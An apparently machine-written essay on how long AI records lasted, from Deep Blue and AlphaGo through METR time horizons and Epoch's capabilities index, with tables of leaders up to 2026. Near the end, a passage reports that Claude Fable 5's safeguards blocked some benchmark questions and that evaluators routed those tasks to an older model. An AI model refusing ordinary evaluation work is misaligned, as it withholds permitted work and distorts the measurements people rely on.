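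The match against Kasparov gives only a rough estimate of Deep Blue's lead over him. Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one, which implies a lead of about 58 Elo points. Because they played only six games, the 95% range runs from roughly 140 points below Kasparov to 310 above him. That range of about 450 points is equal to more than eight years of progress on the SSDF list.

Another method is to estimate Deep Blue's lead over the best ordinary programs of 1997 and find when such programs had improved by that much. A contributor to *Deep Blue vs Rybka*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, had read that the tournament results of Deep Blue's versions implied a lead of about 200 points. SSDF's best program at the end of 1997 had 2,418 points, so a program needed about 2,618 to catch up. The leader at the end of 2000 was 11 points short, and the leader at the end of 2001 had 2,709, so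 this estimate gives 2001. A lead of 100 points would give 1999, and a lead of 400 would give 2006. The contributor thought 200 was too low but still put Deep Blue only four or five years ahead of PC programs, adding that "we can never know for sure".

Search speed gives a much later date. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In another post in the thread, bob quotes a claim, attributed to the machine's designer Feng-hsiung Hsu, that splitting the search among so many chips made it only about 10% efficient, which would make its effective speed about 20 million. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a good desktop computer running Stockfish examined 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021. By this measure, desktops didn't catch up for at least 16 years. But speed is a bad proxy for strength. AlphaZero later beat Stockfish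 while examining 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* (2002) reports that Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, called the PC program Fritz "clearly stronger than Deep Blue, whatever the hardware". Kasparov disagreed and described some of Deep Blue's play as "close to perfection". Both had a stake in the comparison, since Kramnik was about to play Fritz and Kasparov had lost to Deep Blue. ChessBase, which published both opinions, also had a stake because it sells Fritz.

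| Basis for the date | Program that had passed Deep Blue | Length of the record |
|---|---|---|
| A 200-point lead, compared with SSDF ratings | Leader at the end of 2001 | About 4½ years |
| Kramnik's opinion | Fritz, April 2002 | About 5 years |
| Next match win against a reigning world champion | Deep Fritz, 2006 | About 9 years |
| General agreement | Rybka 3, 2008 | About 11 years |

The last row reflects the view of Don, who started the forum thread, that no reasonable person thinks Deep Blue was stronger than Rybka. The two later dates mark when the evidence became convincing, and a better program had probably existed for some time by then. The record most likely ended around 2001 or 2002, but this evidence doesn't rule out a date several years later.

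The chess program AlphaZero is also retired, but its record is easier to date because its opponent, Stockfish, can still be run. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had won 28 games and drawn 72 against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. That result implies a lead of about 100 Elo points, with a 95% range of 68 to 134. If this version of Stockfish was about as strong as Stockfish 8, which led CCRL's rating list in 2016, adding the lead to Stockfish 8's single-processor rating gives AlphaZero a rating of 3,369 to 3,435. The best program on the list was within that range in 2018 and above it in 2019.

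This suggests that AlphaZero's chess record lasted about one or two years. The estimate assumes that AlphaZero would have had the same lead under CCRL's conditions, although DeepMind ran Stockfish on 64 threads and AlphaZero on four TPUs. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) cites a longer match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of only about 52 points, so the record may have stood for less time.

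### Go before AlphaGo

Go programs improved slowly for decades. The first one appeared in 1968, and programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). They took another 30 years to become better than every human.

The Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, gives some idea of how strong Go programs were before modern methods. Its winner played strong teenagers, rated about 6 dan, and received extra stones at the start to make up for the difference in skill. One year, the smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13. Since one stone corresponds to roughly one rank, a program that won with 13 stones was about 8 kyu, the level of a casual club player. The record once went three years without improving, but the contest measured progress in steps of two stones,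 so smaller gains could have gone undetected.

Nobody had found good rules for judging a Go position. In 2006, programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search, which largely avoids the need for them. The program plays many partly random games from the current position, counts how often each move leads to a win, and then plays more games from the moves that have done well so far. Its strength therefore increases with computing power, by about 100 Elo points per doubling in the middle of the range and less at higher levels. Zen, one of the best programs, improved by almost one dan a year on the Go server KGS between 2009 and 2012.

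Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, notes that the highest rank achieved by programs on KGS had recently been rising more slowly than before. Progress sped up again once programmers added neural networks. By January 2016, Facebook's darkfmcts3 had a solid 5-dan rank, two or three ranks above its level a few months earlier, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan.

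AlphaGo was much stronger than any of these, but it also used far more hardware. On one computer with a single GPU, it had an Elo rating of about 2,200, which Brundage describes as only slightly above the leading programs Zen and Crazy Stone. The newest version of Zen may have been as good as the single-GPU AlphaGo. The largest version of AlphaGo used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs and had a rating well over 3,000. Much of AlphaGo's lead therefore came from DeepMind's willingness to use a very large cluster, and a list of records on equal hardware would show a much smaller jump.

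Once DeepMind had taken the lead, its own programs set the next records.

| Version | Made public | Elo rating | Gap to the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | January 2016 | 3,144 | 2 months |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 10 months |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 9 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | October 2017 | 5,185 | Unknown |

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in a match in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result private for about three months. Its record lasted five months, counting from the match.

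### How long AlphaGo Zero remained the strongest Go player

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, says that AlphaZero "slightly outperforms AlphaGo Zero". But AlphaZero played only against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so its win doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero's strength record ended after seven weeks.

The published ratings make such an early end unlikely. AlphaZero's 60–40 win implies a lead of about 70 points over the three-day version, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 144. Goodhill gives ratings of more than 4,000 for the three-day version and almost 5,200 for the 40-day version. AlphaZero would have matched the 40-day version only if the three-day version's rating was about 5,100, which is hard to reconcile with Goodhill's figure of more than 4,000.

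People often suggest two later programs as AlphaGo Zero's successors. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learns a game without being given the rules, which was an important advance in method. DeepMind reported that it matched AlphaZero at Go, but AlphaZero never played the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, so the result doesn't show whether MuZero was stronger than that version. KataGo, an open-source program also from 2019, is easier to test because anyone can run it against other public programs. But DeepMind released neither AlphaGo Zero's code nor its trained network, as Tanksley and Wunsch point out, so the public can't test KataGo against it.

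Games against humans can't link the programs' ratings either. Tanksley and Wunsch report that ELF, Facebook's open-source Go program, beat top human players 20–0. That result shows, with 95% confidence, a lead of at least about 320 rating points. If the ratings are comparable, the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero was almost 1,500 points ahead of Ke Jie, the best human, and should have lost to him only about once in 5,000 games. A short match against humans therefore can't distinguish a program of AlphaGo Zero's strength from one a thousand points weaker.

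Comparing two players through a common opponent works better when the differences in strength are small. Grace uses this method to argue that AlphaGo was superhuman by 2017. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. If that older version could win at least 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the Elo formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win at least half of its games against him. No similar chain of published matches connects AlphaGo Zero's 40-day version to KataGo.

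A stronger program could check AlphaGo Zero's published games for mistakes and compare how often they occur with the rate for other players. The result would depend on the checking program, which would tend to favour moves like its own.

A later program has very probably passed AlphaGo Zero in playing strength. Open-source Go programs have had years to improve, and their developers could build on DeepMind's published method. Nobody can tell from public matches when this happened, whereas AlphaGo Zero's compute record had clearly ended by October 2021.

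### Why some game records last

A list of gaps should treat these records differently. Checkers has been solved, so a program that follows the proof can hold its record forever, and the length of that record doesn't measure the pace of research. The records of Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero also have no visible end, but other programs could surpass them without anyone being able to show it, because both were retired. For retired programs, the list should give a range of possible end dates, since treating their records as still open would make progress look slower than it was.

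A record can also last because people lose interest in breaking it. Claims that checkers was "solved" may have discouraged work on the game after Samuel, though the evidence for this is thin. In Go, Facebook took darkfmcts3 offline after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. DeepMind also moved on to other problems. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo signalled that the techniques were ready for "real-world scientific problems".

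People kept writing chess programs even after machines had far surpassed humans. When DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but not the program, volunteers built their own version, Leela Chess Zero, and trained it on their home computers. Leela won a major computer tournament in February 2019 and led the SSDF list at the end of 2022. Because so many people were still competing, new leaders kept appearing. No chess program that stayed on the lists held its lead for nearly as long as Deep Blue probably did.

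| Game | Longest known or possible gap | Length | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Samuel's program (1963) to Chinook (1990) | Up to 27 years | A new project set out to challenge the world champion |
| Chess | Deep Blue (1997) to an unidentified PC program | 4 to 11 years, most likely about 5 | PC programs and processors kept improving |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero's 40-day version (2017) to an unidentified program | Unknown | Probably passed by a later program, but no public match shows when |

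## Plateaus on machine-learning tests

Unlike a retired Go program, a test usually stays available, so researchers can run new systems on the same questions years later. But when the best score stops rising, it is still unclear whether the methods have stalled, scores are near the maximum the test allows, or researchers have stopped submitting results.

| Cause | New results below the record | Room above the record | Current systems on similar but harder tests |
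|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Many | Plenty | Little improvement |
| Ceiling | Many, close to the record | Little | Clear improvement |
| Neglect | Few or none | Any amount | Clear improvement |

A list of records leaves out results that fell short of the record. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues argue in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (2021) that these results capture an important part of the research activity. They are also the quickest way to spot neglect, because when a test has no new entries, we can't tell whether anyone could have done better.

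### Conversational speech, 2004 to 2011

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Starting in the 1990s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used calls of this kind to test speech recognition systems. The score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Year | System | Word error rate |
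|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2011 | Microsoft, first deep neural network | 16.1% |
| 2013 | IBM, neural network | 11.5% |
| 2015 | IBM, neural networks | 8.0% |
| 2017 | Microsoft, neural networks | 5.1% |

NIST changed the calls between evaluations, so differences of a point or so mean little. In *Rest in Peas* (2010), the blogger Robert Fortner argued from NIST's chart that accuracy had flatlined in 2001, far below human level. Speech recognition systems at the time used a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to judge which speech sound each short slice of audio contained. In 2011, Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft used a deep neural network instead, in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. With the same 309 hours of training speech, the error rate on one set of calls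 fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* by Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012).

Microsoft's 16.1%, the result that ended the stall, doesn't appear to have been a record. It was slightly worse than IBM's figure from 2004, because IBM had combined several systems and used much more training speech. Someone who watched only the best score would have noticed the change a year or two late. The stall therefore lasted seven years if it ended with the new method, and up to nine if it ended with a clearly better score.

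Neglect also contributed. NIST held its last evaluation of English telephone speech in 2004 and then concentrated on recorded meetings, so its chart would not show any later progress on telephone speech. But the methods also seem to have been close to a limit. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for LVCSR* (Sainath, Mohamed and colleagues, 2013) still reported an error rate of 14.5% for a strong IBM system of the older type. That system was trained on about 300 hours of speech, compared with 2,100 for the 2004 system, so researchers had learned to get more out of their data but had not lowered error rates much.

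### ARC-AGI-1, 2019 to 2024

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the test now called ARC-AGI-1 in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

| Date | Best contest program | Language models |
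|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20% | 0% (GPT-3) |
| Start of 2024 | 33% | – |
| Mid-2024 | – | 5% (GPT-4o) |
| December 2024 | 55.5% | 75.7% (preview of o3) |

The two columns use different sets of hidden puzzles. Contest programs also had to run offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the leading commercial models.

Language models gained only five points in four years, while contest programs kept improving, but slowly. Two related methods ended the plateau in 2024. Contest teams began adjusting a model's parameters to each puzzle while solving it, and OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to reason at length before answering. With 172 times as much computation, the o3 preview reached 87.5%. However, the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored only 53% at its medium setting, so publicly available products improved less than the table suggests.

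I would count this as a stall, with two reservations. First, few people were trying before June 2024, when the ARC Prize contest began. It offered over $1 million and attracted 1,430 teams. Second, the methods of 2020 could have done much better than the record suggested. *ARC Prize 2024: Technical Report* notes that the 2020 contest entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, although the best single entry solved only 20%.

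The other reservation is that a test has a floor as well as a ceiling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, so the test can't show that one is much better. GPT-4o did far better than GPT-3 on most tests other than ARC, and some of that progress may have brought language models closer to solving ARC puzzles without yet producing correct answers.

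### METR's time horizons reach their ceiling

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the opposite problem in 2026, when the best models became too good for its tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human, not how long the model works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's horizon as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

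This works well only with enough tasks on both sides of the crossing point. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. If a model can do nearly all of them, its horizon depends on a handful of very long tasks, and for many of those METR has only a guess at how long people would take.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described how uncertain the results had become. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. If horizons double every four months, that gap is over 14 months of progress, so the test could hardly have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model released a year later.

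In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By August it had added no other model. The chart would show an open gap and perhaps the start of a plateau if it were treated as an ordinary list of records, but it couldn't have shown a clear new record even if there had been one.

Missing results made this worse. METR skips some models because it has limited staff and one evaluation usually takes at least a week or two. In August, the chart still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models.

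Other evidence suggests that progress continued. In a report of 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of tests, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which one of its founders called proprietary. Still, even a much smaller speed-up would be hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in May.

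On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have plenty of room to improve on these tasks, so if their scores stay flat, it won't be because they have reached the maximum.

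### How far to trust the horizons themselves

Adding longer tasks raises the test's ceiling but also changes the test, as METR had done before. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more tasks. Most models' new estimates fell within the old error ranges, but the estimated growth trend changed slightly. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A jump or flat stretch that coincides with such a change may be caused by it.

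Two outside analyses of the older tasks suggest that the long-run trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. However, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

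Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI improved at a constant rate, it would move quickly through the first range and then seem to slow down.

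The tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks at the company on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with METR-style horizons that he extrapolated from other test scores. At an 80% success rate, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model as of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes. He argues that real-world ability is growing far more slowly than the charts imply.

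Naam's ratio compares an extrapolation with one company's internal estimates, so I wouldn't rely on its exact size. But OpenAI's success rates are far below 100%, which makes them a better guide to whether progress has stalled than a test on which the best models already score close to the maximum.

### What studies of many tests found

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues studied about 2,000 results on 25 popular tests from the website Papers With Code. They linked each result to its paper and grouped researchers into communities based on more than shared authorship. Communities that kept working on a test, spanned several institutions or mixed companies with universities were more likely to set records. If so, a record may stand for a long time partly because one persistent group has moved on, much as DeepMind did after AlphaGo Zero. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that their results don't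 extend beyond these tests, which were popular and therefore unlikely to have been neglected much.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covered far more tests, 3,765 in computer vision and language processing. (A summary of the journal version gives 1,688 tests but the same main findings.) A large fraction of the tests quickly approached their ceilings. Many others never came into wide use, so their records are weak evidence of what the field could do. The study also found that progress on many tasks came in unforeseen bursts, so the sudden end of the speech recognition plateau was not unusual.

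Researchers may have neglected more tests during the period these studies cover. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of dataset use in machine learning between 2015 and 2020, found that researchers increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. The other tests would then receive fewer entries, even in a growing field.

Most of these results came before modern language models. The closest later work, by Ho and colleagues, combines tests instead of classifying the history of each one, because models now go from very low scores to very high ones so quickly that single tests are of little use for tracking long-run trends. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Grok 4 scored 87% two years later, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year*.

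Raw scores also make progress near 100% look smaller than it is. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors. One common correction uses the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The odds rise from 9 to 19, about the same proportional increase as when a score rises from 50% to 68%, although the rise to 68% looks more than three times as large on a chart of raw scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues, relies on a similar S-shaped relation between ability and score.

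Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for changes in the pace of progress on several such measures. Progress had sped up on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models by reinforcement learning. A fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no change, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change.

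### Recent tests that went from near zero to high scores

Several of the hardest recent tests had no long plateau at all.

| Test | Published | Best score at launch | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7%, September 2026 | Just over 5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

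ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid puzzle as ARC-AGI-1 but leaves out puzzles that simple trial-and-error search could solve. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% in November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% three months later. Because ARC-AGI-2 is a separate test, its low starting scores don't mean that models got worse after o3's success on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games without instructions. The launch score in the table comes from the April revision of ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026); the original version gave 0.37%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

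On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the comparable figure. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses is larger than the record's 33-point gain since July, so a list that mixed scores from the two would greatly exaggerate the speed of progress.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The launch score is for the original 50 problems, and the later one is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model that correctly solves a flawed problem may get no credit, so scores on the old set could have stopped rising well short of 100%. Part of the increase from about 5% to 97.6% may therefore come from the corrections, but they can't explain most of it.

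Scores may still stall on some tests, despite these rapid climbs. People who write a hard test often discard questions that current models can answer, which partly explains the low starting scores. The leading developers also tried these tests immediately, with far larger budgets than the ARC contest teams had in 2020. And tests attract attention when their scores move, so a less popular test may have stayed flat since 2024 without anyone writing about it.

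Replacing finished tests is also getting harder. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that each new generation costs more to build, because the tasks have to be difficult for better models and people still have to attempt them for comparison. GPQA's price of about $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024. If test makers can't keep up, more records will stop moving because of the ceiling. This has already happened to FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI declared saturated in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

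## How long leading language models have stayed in front since 2023

The hardest tests now go from almost unsolved to almost solved in about a year, so no single test can rank the leading language models over the whole period since 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers the whole period by combining many tests. On the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed in front for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced this record on 8 July. Later leaders have typically stayed in front for about seven weeks, but many of them overtook the previous leader by a very small margin, and some changes of lead depend on which edition of the index we use.

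### How the index combines tests

The ECI gives every model a capability, C, and every test a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The model's expected score on the test is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo system, with a test in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, models at 140, 150 and 160 should score about 12%, 50% and 88%. Models at 170 and 180 should both score over 98%, so this test is almost useless for telling which of them is better.

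Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the actual scores. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* compares the method to item response theory, which examiners use to score people who answered different questions. Models that took several tests link those tests to one another. If models A and B took an old test, and B and C took a newer one, B's two scores show how much harder the newer test is, so A can be compared with C. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, found that the estimated capabilities rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though they had not given the statistical model any dates.

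The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a half-point lead would mean handling tasks about 7% longer.

A model needs results on at least four tests to get a score. The number of tests grew from nearly 40 at launch to more than 50 by mid-2026. Some results come from developers, who may select flattering ones, so Epoch AI adds results from its own evaluations and from independent leaderboards. Neither source corrects for developers training their models to do well on popular tests.

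### The leaders since GPT-4

The table uses Epoch AI's published scores, from its data of 1 September 2026. As in the list of compute records, one column counts any increase as a record and the other requires a margin, here two points over the last record counted.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Days in front, any increase | Days in front, two-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 | 426 |
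| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 | – |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 | 122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 | – |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 104 | 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 16 | – |
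| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 | 113 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 | – |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 | 84 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 | – |
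| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 | open, 131 by 1 September |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | open, 84 by 1 September | – |

The table has at most one leader per date. Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, also beat the standing record but came out on the same day as a better one. Counting them would add leads of zero days and lower the median for no good reason.

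The 16 finished leads after GPT-4 lasted a median of 48 days, which agrees with the seven weeks Epoch AI found in its July analysis. That analysis counted 17 leaders after GPT-4 through June 2026. The September data also include 17, but the last is Claude Fable 5, which had not taken the lead in the July data.

In both editions, o1 has the second-longest finished lead, at 98 days in July and 104 in September. The lengths differ because the July edition lists the next leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, under 25 March and the September edition lists it under 31 March.

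Using publication dates instead of release dates would change this part of the list much more. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 15 days after o1's publication date, but didn't release it until April. With publication dates, o1 would have led for 15 days and o3 for 172. Release dates are more suitable here because the ECI score is for the o3 that OpenAI released, not the December preview.

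Claude Fable 5 probably lost its lead soon after the period covered by the table. Its successor, Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both came out in early September, so Fable 5 most likely led for 12 or 13 weeks.

### How secure GPT-4's year in front is

GPT-4's score is one of the least certain in the table, with a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1, and Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. The length of GPT-4's lead is more certain, because the best model from any other developer in 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored 121.1, about five points lower.

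The closest challenger was an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, also from OpenAI, which Epoch AI dates to 25 January 2024. It scored 0.2 points below GPT-4. If it was really the better model, GPT-4 led for 317 days instead of 352. The lead would also be 317 days if the original GPT-4 was only as good as its June 2023 update, which scored 121.9, because no other model passed that score before January 2024.

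A bigger uncertainty is that the September data has no score for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which broke GPT-4's training-compute record in December 2023. If Gemini was also more capable, GPT-4's lead in capability lasted only about nine months. That would still be far longer than any later lead that has ended.

The ECI also doesn't score models from before 2023, so it can only show that GPT-4's lead is the longest since then. Epoch AI thinks it's unlikely that an earlier model led for longer, but its provisional scores for pre-2023 models are very uncertain.

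### Small leads and wide error ranges

Of the 17 changes of lead in the table, nine were by less than two points and four by less than one. In the July data, for example, GPT-5 Pro led GPT-5 by half a point, 150.5 to 150.0, and their error ranges almost entirely overlapped (147.4 to 157.3 for GPT-5 Pro and 147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5).

Comparing the ranges this way overstates the uncertainty about which model is better. GPT-5 has a range in the July data even though the scale fixes its score at exactly 150. The ranges therefore probably include errors in the scale as a whole, which move many models together without changing their order.

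In the September data, GPT-5 has no range, and GPT-5 Pro's has narrowed to between 148.9 and 152.5. If GPT-5 is fixed at 150 in the calculation, as the missing range suggests, GPT-5 Pro was between 1.1 points worse and 2.5 points better. That range is much narrower than before, but we still can't tell which model was ahead.

Requiring a two-point margin removes the least certain changes of leader. By the conversion from the index's launch, two points correspond to a METR time horizon about a third longer. With this margin, GPT-4's lead grows to 14 months, ending with GPT-4o, and the median length of later leads that have ended doubles to about 100 days. Epoch AI expected several leads to lengthen "moderately" if only statistically significant changes counted. A fixed margin is cruder than a significance test, but the doubling suggests that the effect on the typical lead could be large.

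Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the margin by 0.04 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro cleared it by 0.01. In the July data, GPT-5.2 Pro was only 1.3 points above Gemini 3 Pro and would not have counted as a new leader. Gemini 3 Pro would then have led for 79 days, until GPT-5.3 Codex, instead of 23. The median is less sensitive to these small score differences than any single lead is.

### How a new edition can move a lead

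Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so adding new models or test results can change older models' scores. These changes are usually small, but many leads are small enough for them to matter. The scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are an example.

| Scores | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | In front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's July analysis | 161.0 | 161.3 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Epoch AI's data of 1 September | 162.5 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 |

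The news site ProPakistani also reported that Fable 5 was ahead in the same contest, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. It described this as Anthropic's first lead on the index in over a year.

If Fable 5 was ahead, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead ended after 47 days, an ordinary length. If Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind, GPT-5.5 Pro would have led for at least 131 days, the longest run since GPT-4, because no other model in the September data scores higher. The closest of the others is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 24 July, at 161.6.

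Fable 5 was also unusually hard to score because its safeguards blocked some questions. Evaluators who used it through Anthropic's programming interface could either count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had Opus 4.8 answer about 8% of the tasks in its index. Counting those tasks as failures would have lowered the score. The ECI draws on several evaluators, so their choices may have affected Fable 5's position, though nobody has published a figure for the effect.

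### A second index in autumn 2026

The Artificial Analysis index offers a check on the ECI and more detail about the autumn. It averages a model's results with fixed weights instead of inferring each test's difficulty. The fifth version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 27 October, uses nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. Tests with private questions or hidden answers, which are harder for developers to train on, make up 60% of the weight.

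| Date | Leader | Score | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
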